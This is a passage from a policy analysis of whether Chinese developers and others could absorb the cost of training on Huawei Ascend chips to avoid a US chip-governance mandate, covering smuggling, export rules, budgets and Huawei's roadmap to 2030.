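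The November rule is meant to end this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Within two weeks, three of the largest customers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, were redirecting part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). It is now considering moving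 up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Faisal (2026), in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*, reports that the three companies haven't settled on amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

These decisions put rough limits on the penalty that the companies perceive. While they could rent Nvidia chips, they kept a large budget for them despite political encouragement to buy from Huawei, so they must have considered Ascends more expensive for at least some of their work. Now that they may lose access, they would rather use Ascends than go without chips, so the penalty can't be so high that the work is no longer worth doing. The range between those limits is wide, but the change shows that a penalty large enough to keep a customer with Nvidia may be far too small to make that customer give up computing.

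### The cheapest way round the mandate

Training on Ascends is only one way to avoid a governance mechanism, and a developer will choose the cheapest way after accounting for the risk of getting caught. Deterrence therefore depends on the lowest penalty available to that developer. A tenfold penalty on Ascends would not deter a developer that could get the same result another way for twice the normal cost.

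Older Nvidia chips are the clearest example. A mandate would not cover H200s already abroad when it begins. At the price used earlier, an H200 costs about 2.2 times as much per useful FLOP as a GB300. For the developer that wanted to keep its run secret, moving to H200s would add $96 million and require no porting, because they run its existing software. That is less than half of the $200 million it expects to lose from a leak, so it would leave covered chips after all. It would need roughly 40,000 H200s for 100 days, which would be hard to find but are only a small part of what Nvidia has sold.

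A developer that plans ahead can get an even lower penalty, close to 1, by buying B300s at today's price before the mandate takes effect. The thousands offered for resale in November show that such chips are available outside China, at least for now. The penalty would rise as newer covered chips appeared, but that may not matter to a developer that needs only one secret run.

In China, the alternative to the Ascend is smuggled Nvidia chips. In late 2025 a smuggled B300 server cost only about a fifth more to own and run than a legal one in America, far less than the penalty for any Ascend in the central case. The Ascend's high cost therefore did not deter developers who had a reliable supply of smuggled chips at the time. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm's data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip, with its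 server and cooling, uses 1.4 to 2 kW, a range that covers a mix of H100s and newer chips, that is 1.1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, all the Ascends in customers' hands at the end of 2026 will come to about 1.6 million.

Other ways around a mandate may cost less than the high estimate for Ascend chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training spread over many small sites costs about three times as much as training at one site.

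Closing one route therefore helps only until a developer switches to the next cheapest. Washington has recently closed or narrowed two routes by prosecuting smugglers and restricting remote access, and location checks would make smuggling harder still. CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers, but it also finds serious shortcomings in them. If all these measures work, the Ascend penalty will matter much more to a Chinese laboratory in 2027 than it did in 2025. A company elsewhere will still be able to use older Nvidia chips, which will keep its cost of avoidance below the Ascend penalty.

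### Decisive in a race, or small against the stakes

On one reading of these numbers, a penalty of two or three would deter AI developers because they are racing each other. A laboratory with a fixed budget and a cost penalty of 2.9 gets about a third as much computation as a rival that spends the same amount on covered chips. If Tencent moved half of its planned $4.2 billion to Ascends, and the central training penalty applied to all of that half, it would lose about a third of its expected computation. A laboratory could instead wait for costs to fall, but it would be nine to 12 months late. In a market where customers switch quickly to the best model, either the lost computation or the delay could wipe out most of what the developer hoped to gain by avoiding the mechanism.

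The penalty can also be seen as too small to deter a developer, given what is at stake. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the central penalty adds about $490 million, or about 12% of what Tencent alone planned to spend on Nvidia chips next year. Chinese buyers have paid double for servers that come without support and could expose them to sanctions. A company that expects to make billions from a model, or a government that considers it a matter of national security, could treat the extra cost as minor.

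The disagreement is partly about whether money or time is scarcer. A developer that can raise more money can pay the penalty and start training now, as long as it can find the chips. If it can't raise the money, it has to train a smaller model or wait. The second reading is therefore more convincing for rich developers and for training runs that need no more chips than are available.

Racing also doesn't always make a developer more likely to stay on covered chips, because it makes delays from the mechanism matter more as well as delays from switching. If reporting to a regulator takes a week and moving to Ascends takes three months, a developer in a hurry has even more reason to comply. But if the regulator can hold up the training run for a year, that developer has more reason to switch to Ascends.

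## Which developers could absorb the penalty

A developer that is willing to pay the penalty must also be able to. That takes four things:

1. money for the extra cost, and for buying or renting a cluster in the first place
2. access to enough scarce chips
3. engineers who can make those chips run fast
4. tolerance of delay and legal risk

A developer needs all four. Money can partly make up for a lack of the others, since a rich company can outbid rivals or hire better engineers. But even a rich company can't buy chips that Huawei hasn't made or stop the US government from penalising buyers.

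On the central estimate, using Ascends instead of GB300s adds about $23 million to the cost of a training run the size of Kimi K3's, $490 million to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $2.5 billion to one of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For a Chinese lab whose alternative is a licensed H200, the added cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run falls to about $180 million.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

China's largest technology companies have enough money to absorb the penalty. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, raised its planned 2026 capital spending to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). The extra $490 million is less than 2% of that. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) puts the company's first-half revenue at $120 billion. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least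 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about $19 billion a year.

Tencent's capital spending reached 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) in the first three quarters of 2026, almost half of it in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* notes that the spending turned free cash flow negative. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) nevertheless reports that Tencent doesn't plan to cut back next year.

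Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that US restrictions had left every Chinese company with less advanced computing power, whether rented abroad or built at home. He said that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result, but that domestic chips could fully support inference (郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Tencent spends $12 billion a quarter and still has this problem, so money presumably cannot solve it.

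ByteDance's orders show how tight supply is. TechNode reported that the company planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascends in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. At September's price of 80,000 yuan per chip, 40 billion yuan would buy about 500,000 of the 950PR, slightly fewer than the minimum of 515,000 needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. ByteDance wants the chips for its Doubao chatbot and its cloud customers.

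The November rule on remote access makes the shortage worse. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies above a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Foreign data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

All three companies are also developing or backing alternatives to Huawei's chips. According to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), Alibaba is relying more on its own T-Head unit, ByteDance is putting more money into its own processors, and Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. These chips need the same scarce factories and materials as Huawei's. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, describes Huawei, ByteDance and the chipmaker Hygon competing for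 substrates, the boards that hold the dies. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030.

### How Huawei's chips are shared out

Huawei doesn't publish how it decides who gets its chips, but orders give some indication. It expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. ByteDance would account for nearly half of that if it bought everything it planned to. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 chips is about 1% of the Ascends Huawei will make this year, although DeepSeek's models are a large part of why other companies want Ascends.

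If those 16,000 chips are 950s, they could complete only a third to two thirds of a K3-sized run in 100 days. The 160,000 that DeepSeek plans to install could complete three to six such runs in the same time. DeepSeek could therefore absorb the penalty at K3's scale if Huawei fills the order and DeepSeek's engineers can avoid the problems that ended their 2025 attempt.

Late buyers have little chance of getting new chips quickly. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A developer that decided today to move a large run to Ascends would have to take chips that Huawei intended for someone else.

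Smaller laboratories such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have less money than the technology giants, but they could probably afford the penalty on a K3-sized run, especially if they rented the chips. A cluster for that run would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion, and they would have more trouble finding the chips than paying the penalty. For a run 20 times as large, they would need a partner with far more money. A TechNode headline in September put Z.ai's latest financing at around $5 billion. The extra $490 million for the larger run would be a tenth of that, but the cluster of 950PRs would cost $11 billion to $21 billion, two to four times what Z.ai raised.

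### Huawei and the Chinese state

Huawei is the developer best placed to absorb the penalty. Its engineers know the chips better than anyone and have trained the Pangu models on them. The US has sanctioned the company since 2019, so new legal threats have little effect on it. Huawei also pays production cost for its chips instead of the market price. If a 950PR costs $3,000 to make, which is a guess, the central estimate of the penalty falls from 2.9 to about 2.

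That saving is smaller than it looks, because demand exceeds supply and Huawei could sell every chip it keeps. Using 515,000 950PR chips for its own training run would postpone about $6 billion of sales, half of its expected AI chip revenue this year. Huawei could sell or rent out the chips after the run, but its customers would have to wait.

The Chinese government could tell them to wait. It also has the money. Its third national chip investment fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($51 billion), about a hundred times the extra cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ run. The fund invests in chipmakers and doesn't pay for training, but its size gives an idea of what the state will spend on chips. State-owned China Telecom has already trained a model on domestic hardware, though it is far smaller than current frontier models. For a run near the frontier, the state would probably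 have to borrow engineers from Huawei or the private laboratories.

Subsidies to buyers can remove only part of the penalty. In the central case, the chip itself accounts for only about $3,000 of a 950PR's $7,000 yearly cost. If the state paid half the chip's price, the penalty would fall from 2.9 to 2.3. If it gave the chips away, the penalty would still be 1.6, because the buyer would need so many more of them. The electricity discounts for domestic chips make even less difference.

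Directives have had mixed results. *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, a March 2026 Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that Huawei struggled to sell the 910C in large quantities to big private companies despite a government campaign. They became more interested when the 950PR arrived with better support for software written for Nvidia chips. ByteDance's turn to Ascends also came after it lost access to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

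More recent orders leave companies less choice. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, while Washington required them to use any H200s inside China, so at first none shipped. It also reports that officials are pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. A company that obeys both governments may have no covered chip to compare with the Ascend, in which case its extra cost doesn't come from a governance mandate.

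### American guidance on using Ascends

An American or allied company faces a different obstacle. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to US export rules if they know that it is connected with a violation of those rules. The guidance applies it to Chinese AI chips as follows:

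- Chinese designers probably used American software, or the factory used machines based on American technology, so US export rules apply to the chip even if it never leaves China.
- Sending the design to the factory, or the finished chip back to the designer, therefore probably required a US licence.
- Without that licence, making the chip probably broke the rules.
- Anyone who knows this and then uses the chip risks breaking them too.

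The BIS guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It also covers any other Chinese-designed chip that meets the performance limits in entry 3A090. The 950 does, because its 1 PFLOPS at eight bits gives it a score of about 8,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800. Users are supposed to ask their supplier for proof of the required licences, which Huawei is most unlikely to have. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. BIS exempts only people who obtain a chip to analyse or test it.

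The law firm Freshfields concludes that the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use of these chips (*BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The guidance applies to foreigners as well as Americans, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes it as notice to companies everywhere that the chips were likely made in violation of US rules. Because the prohibition depends on what a company knows, this notice makes it harder to claim ignorance.

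The guidance still appears to be in force. The November rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's framework for AI chip exports, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which the guidance relies on. There seems to be no public enforcement case over the use of an Ascend chip, so nobody knows how a court would treat the presumption.

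Even a small chance of enforcement can cost more than the chips. If a company had a 2% chance of losing access to American technology, and losing it would cost $20 billion (both figures are invented), the expected loss would be $400 million. That would raise the effective penalty on the 5 × 10²⁶ run from 2.9 to 4.4. Companies that already depend on Nvidia chips, American cloud services or American customers have the most to lose, and they include almost every large developer outside China.

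Chinese companies seem to take the risk less seriously. ByteDance earns a great deal abroad, including from TikTok, yet it planned its multibillion-dollar Ascend purchase after BIS issued the guidance. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips but declined to name the maker. The guidance may have affected Chinese companies' disclosures more than their purchases.

### Buyers outside China

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had not completed a confirmed export of Ascends by late August 2026, despite more than a year of trying. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, and only its second-best model, because it was making too few 910Cs.

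In its bid for a project in Egypt, Huawei offered 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training and 600 Ascends for inference. Even under the more favourable of Cunningham's assumptions, the training chips would need almost five years to complete a K3-sized run. The State Department tried to organise a rival bid from American companies. After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

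Malaysia is a closer test of the guidance. In September its government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that nothing had been signed and that no government had yet publicly defied the guidance. The extra cost of one 5 × 10²⁶ run would use up the project's budget. At Chinese prices, that budget would buy roughly 19,000 Ascend 910Cs with surrounding equipment, enough for a K3-sized run if everything went well.

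Gulf buyers have far more money, but also more to lose by buying Ascends. Lee reports that in November 2025 the US government authorised American chip exports to G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. Buying Ascends could put those authorisations at risk, and the buyers would get only a small number of slower chips in return.

Foreign developers may find it easier to rent Ascend chips than to import them. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Renting could therefore give a foreign developer the benefit of some of Huawei's engineering skill, though the guidance forbids using the chips as well as buying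 them. Huawei is also considering other markets, as Patrick reports in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Russia, Iran and North Korea can't legally buy covered chips, so a mandate gives them no new reason to choose Ascends, and they have little to fear from the guidance. They may also have enough money. The FBI attributed to North Korea the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is three times the extra cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ run. But Huawei can't meet demand at home, and none of the three countries is known to have engineers who have trained models on tens of thousands of Ascends, so China would have to decide to supply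 both the chips and the engineers.

Private groups without state backing are the least able to pay. On the central estimate, $10 million buys less than a third of a K3-sized run on Ascends, not counting experiments or salaries. Such a group would do better to fine-tune a model that someone else has released, which it could do on consumer cards that no mandate covers.

### The actors compared

The table compares the $490 million with the money each actor has or plans to spend. The figures measure different things, so they are only a rough guide. The two marked as examples are invented.

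| Actor | Money | $490 million as a share | Limit that binds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state | $51 billion chip fund | 1% | Chips, for the largest runs |
| Huawei | $12 billion AI chip revenue, 2026 | 4% | Chips it could otherwise sell |
| ByteDance | $30 billion capital spending, 2026 | under 2% | Chips |
| Alibaba | about $19 billion a year, planned | 3% | Chips |
| Tencent | $25 billion capital spending, nine months | 2% | Chips |
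| Z.ai | about $5 billion financing | 10% | Chips at K3's scale, money above it |
| Large US or allied company | $10 billion programme (example) | 5% | Legal risk |
| Gulf state companies | State funds | small | Legal risk |
| Malaysia's national project | $494 million | 99% | Money |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | Not comparable | – | Chips, then engineers |
| Private group | $10 million (example) | 4,900% | Money |

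A Chinese national programme is the hardest case to judge because its ability to absorb the penalty depends on the size of the run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 30% to 55% of a year's Ascend output, which the state could make other buyers give up. For a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the state would have to wait longer than 100 days or also use Nvidia chips, however much it was willing to pay.

The Gulf companies are a hard case because they avoid Ascends partly to keep their access to Nvidia chips, which depends on American policy. If Washington withdrew that access, the threat of losing it would no longer deter them much, and the shortage of Ascends would become the main obstacle. Malaysia is partway to this position because the November rule requires a licence for most advanced American chips sent there.

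### Whether a mandate reaches the developers that matter

A critic could object that the developers best able to absorb the penalty are the ones it is most important for a mandate to cover. The table largely supports this for China. Huawei, ByteDance and the state have money and engineers, worry less than others about US law, and are the most likely to train powerful models that American regulators would want to know about. The objection is weaker for American and allied companies. They have as much money and better engineers, but the guidance makes Ascends a poor way for them to avoid a mandate.

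A mandate still binds everyone else, as supporters can point out, but this matters less if those others, such as an honest Malaysian data centre, would have stayed on covered chips anyway. The argument is much stronger when applied to smuggling, because the chips that reach Chinese laboratories often pass through intermediaries in third countries. If it becomes harder for those intermediaries to divert chips, even the richest Chinese buyer has to compete for a limited number of Ascends.

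If the aim is instead to let regulators see large training runs, the mandate could leave them knowing less about any run that moves to Ascends. A very large run would probably attract attention anyway, because it would take half a year's output from a market already short of chips. But a run the size of Kimi K3's needs only 1% to 3% of that year's output, and a Chinese company could easily fit it into an order it had already placed.

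## Whether a mandate would shrink the penalty

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that a mandate would make Chinese chips better and so weaken its own deterrent. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A governance mechanism makes covered chips less attractive to foreign buyers.
2. Some of those buyers turn to Huawei.
3. Their money and bug reports improve Huawei's chips and software.
4. The cost penalty falls, so more developers can afford to avoid the mechanism.

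Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, described the first two steps most directly in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* (DQIndia, March). He predicted that Chinese companies "would market their products as tracking-free" and that American allies would have to choose between faster chips and ones they trusted more. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise warns of "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The association (2025) had already objected to another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, arguing that barriers "could cause global customers to look to foreign competitors".

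Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, applies the later steps of the argument to export controls. In a statement to Congress on 1 December, he said that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to grow, and compared this to the "mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). In May, he said of Huawei, "They're flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Some officials agree, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

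A location check would give honest buyers much less reason to switch to Huawei than an export ban does, because Nvidia's chips would stay on sale at the same speed. Buyers of smuggled chips would lose their supply if the check worked, so the mandate would help Huawei most by stopping smuggling. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. If buyers spent that much on Ascends instead, the amount would equal 40% to 60% of the AI chip revenue Huawei expects this year.

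### Would buyers distrust covered chips?

Location checks would cost little. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of servers to run the checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about $2 for each chip Nvidia will make in 2026. Compliance staff and audits would add to that, but if buyers leave, it will almost certainly be because of distrust rather than cost.

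The best evidence of distrust comes from China. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weaker chip made for China. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. No law required a tracking mechanism in the H20, so discussion of one was enough for Beijing to object.

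But Beijing had other reasons to discourage Nvidia purchases. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that American controls are building the rival Washington fears. He also points out that China steers its companies away from Nvidia and launched its latest chip fund in May 2024, a year before the Chip Security Act. EconoTimes notes that Chinese restrictions have since stopped Nvidia from selling all the H200s that its American licences cover. Those chips carry no mandated mechanism either.

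Chinese buyers seem much less worried. Since the backdoor allegations, they have paid several times the American price for smuggled Nvidia servers. Huang conceded to senators on 3 December that smuggling continues (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre the week before. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government can use a tracking rule as a pretext, but weak evidence that engineers would give up a faster chip because of one.

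CSIS also compares the Act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s device with encryption keys that the US government could obtain. Foreign firms won customers by selling alternatives without such keys. The comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper chip exposed what people were saying, while a timing check shows only roughly where a machine is. Good encryption software was also cheap for foreign firms to write, but no one can make a frontier AI chip cheaply. Flynn's complaint that the March text mentioned "workload verification methods" is stronger, because customers have far more reason to object to reporting what their chips are doing than to reporting where the chips are.

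Nvidia is now running something close to a test of this. On 30 November it said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). The programme will cover more than 100,000 chips and use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool Nvidia announced in December 2025. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia announced the programme on the eve of hostile hearings, so it may have been willing to lose a few customers. But if those providers stay, the trade groups' prediction will look doubtful, at least for checks run by a company rather than a government.

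### Would they go to Huawei?

A buyer who distrusts covered chips still needs an alternative. American guidance treats any use of an Ascend as a probable violation, and Huawei had not completed a confirmed export by late August. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to benefit from distrust too, but none of them sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best training chips in large numbers.

Supporters of the Act expect it to reduce foreign demand for Huawei's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that strict export limits from the Commerce Department push countries towards Chinese chips, while generous ones let smugglers divert more American chips. Location checks could let the department approve more sales without losing track of the hardware. Malaysia, for example, has been considering Ascends for a national project, and since November most advanced American chips sent there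 have needed a licence. If a location check persuaded the department to grant those licences, the mandate would take a customer away from Huawei.

That benefit depends on Commerce approving more exports, which it may not do. Some advocates of controls wouldn't want it to, at least for China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that the United States shouldn't sell any powerful chips there. Outside China, though, the supporters have the stronger argument for now, because Huawei has so few chips to offer.

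### What extra demand did in 2026

Demand for Ascends rose sharply in 2026 even though no mandate was in force, which gives some idea of what another increase would do. Ascend prices rose, and TrendForce reports that other Chinese designers raised theirs at the same time, with Cambricon quoting 20% to 30% more for its next chip than two months earlier. Iluvatar CoreX met ByteDance's orders partly by handing over processors it had intended for its own use, which did not increase the total supply.

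The quoted price of a 950DT rose by roughly $6,000 to $12,000 between July and September, and memory costs explain some of that increase. Epoch AI assumes that all the memory in the chip costs about $2,200, so even a fourfold rise in that cost would account for only the low end of that range. Scarcity probably explains the rest.

The higher prices raised the penalty for anyone using Ascends. At the 950PR's January price, the central cost penalty would have been about 2.6 instead of 2.9. A mandate that sent more buyers to Huawei next year would probably raise it too, because *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admits its supply can't keep up with demand.

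China's memory makers, with state support, are already expanding as fast as their equipment and yields allow, which limits how many more factories higher prices could pay for over several years. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory will grow from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. CXMT plans that growth with or without a mandate. I expect foreign demand to matter more towards the end of the decade, when Huawei might have spare chips and need buyers.

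### What Huawei learns from its customers

Software could improve sooner because it needs no new factories. Nvidia's engineers learn from frontier laboratories which kernels are slow and what the next models will need, then adjust the software and the next chip. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could give Huawei similar feedback. They have a strong incentive to tune scarce hardware, and because they often publish their models, they may share more about their designs than American laboratories would.

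Huawei has also made the job easier. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 has hardware support for SIMT, the thread-based programming style CUDA relies on, according to Epoch AI. AI agents that write kernels should also help.

A mandate would do little to improve Ascends if it only drove an ordinary data centre in Malaysia to use them, because its bug reports would rarely concern frontier training. Cutting off smuggled chips would do much more, because it would push China's best engineers to use Ascends for their hardest work. Export controls, the November rule on renting chips abroad and Beijing's own orders already push them that way, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement the mandate would cause.

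Software improvements also have a limit. If Ascends used as much of their peak speed for useful work as Nvidia's chips do, the central penalty would fall from 2.9 to 1.9. Going much lower would require cheaper or faster hardware.

Anthropic trains models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia's, and Apple pre-trained its 2024 language models on TPUs, so determined laboratories can leave CUDA. But TSMC makes both TPUs and Trainium chips on advanced processes, and both use memory from the leading suppliers. A laboratory moving to Ascends has a hardware problem in addition to the software problem that Anthropic and Apple had to overcome.

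### The two roadmaps

In September 2025, Huawei scheduled the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, according to Caixin Global (2025). A year later it moved the 960 forward to the first quarter of 2027 and added a second version, the 960PR, for the third quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). The 980, due in 2029, should double the 970's performance.

The Ascend speeds below come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, except the 960PR's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what had been expected, which suggests about 8 PFLOPS. The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

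| Chip | Expected | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960 | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | – | about 8 | – | – |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | – | 38 | 256 | 31 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | – | – | – |

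Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to grow from about seven times now to 17.5 times next year. The larger figure is Rubin's FP4 speed divided by the Ascend 950's, and Epoch AI calculated it before Huawei moved the 960 forward. The new date changes the result a good deal, and so does the number format:

| Comparison | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and Ascend 950 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950 | 8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
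| Rubin and Ascend 960 | 4 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

The BF16 entry for the 960 assumes the chip runs BF16 at half its FP8 speed, as the 950 does. If Huawei delivers the 960 on time, the FP8 gap in 2027 will be about ninefold, still nearly double today's. The BF16 gap will hardly change, because Nvidia has put most of Rubin's improvement into lower-precision formats. A developer that trains in BF16 will therefore fall behind much less than the headline figure suggests.

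Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The Ascend 970 should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 arrived. The Ascend 960 would roughly match the H100 a little over four years after the H100's launch.

Faster Ascends won't necessarily be cheaper per operation. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Huawei has to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more dies per package. The 960 has twice the FP8 speed of the 950DT but also twice the memory. If it costs twice as much, the cost per operation stays the same. A developer would still benefit from needing half as many chips, since a smaller cluster fails less often. The 970 is more promising on cost because it doubles the speed again without adding memory.

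### Supply to 2030

A given quantity of HBM makes half as many 960s as full-memory 950DTs, but both sets of chips have the same total FP8 speed, so the 960 doesn't ease the HBM shortage.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM alone would be enough for Ascend chips equivalent to about one million H100s in 2028. That is barely more than this year's 880,000, which rely heavily on stockpiled foreign memory and on the slower memory in the 950PR. The limit on Ascend production might therefore rise little over the next two years unless Huawei keeps using slower memory or smuggles in more HBM. Smuggling ten times the domestic supply in 2028 would raise output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

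In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories start two million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, though only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs more Ascends than Huawei will make this year, but would take only 7% to 20% of that later output. If a mandate takes effect in December 2027, the supply ceiling may still prevent such a run for about two years, and may then provide much less protection.

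### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to overcome SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic on top of each other. Two layers fit up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die. Huawei reports that its first phone chip built this way, released this year, has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher clock speed. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 using 5 nm-class layers.

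The first folded Ascend, the 990, isn't due until 2030, because an AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei could avoid most of that loss by bonding only dies that pass testing, and US controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment it would need. But it would still have to power and cool two layers in the space of one.

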